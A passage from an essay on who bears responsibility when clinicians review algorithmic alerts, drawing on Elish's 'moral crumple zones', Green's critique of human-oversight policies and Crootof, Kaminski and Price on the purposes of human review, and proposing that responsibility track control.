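Sánchez writes that an identified clinician is accountable for unaided reasoning, whereas accountability for algorithmic support spreads across developers, hospitals and users. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), worries that blame will instead settle on the nearest person. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for a failure, and so protects the technology, despite having had little control over it.

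One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators.

If a hospital gave one clinician all the suicide-risk alerts from the Kaiser Permanente study, enough work for about ten people, and made her responsible for every decision, she would be to blame for the patients she had no time to call.

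Ben Green makes a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that such policies require. A requirement for human review can then make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public could then review the justification and the evidence.

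Green wrote about government decisions, and some medical reviewers, such as the radiologists in MASAI, do better than his argument would suggest. But that trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce before relying on human review. The Kenyan trial, where a panel considered most responses to red alerts unjustified, better illustrates his concern.

Another reply is that reviewers do more than correct errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several purposes for human reviewers, including giving reasons for a decision and treating the affected person with dignity. A psychiatrist who rarely improves on the software's diagnosis can still explain it to the patient and listen to her objections. This is a good reason to keep the psychiatrist, but it doesn't make the psychiatrist a reliable check on the software.

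Removing all responsibility from the reviewer would leave some patients with nobody to hold accountable, especially where a claim against the manufacturer is hard to win. A fairer rule would tie responsibility to control, so the psychiatrist would answer for flags she had the time and information to examine, and the hospital for flags it sent to an overloaded inbox.
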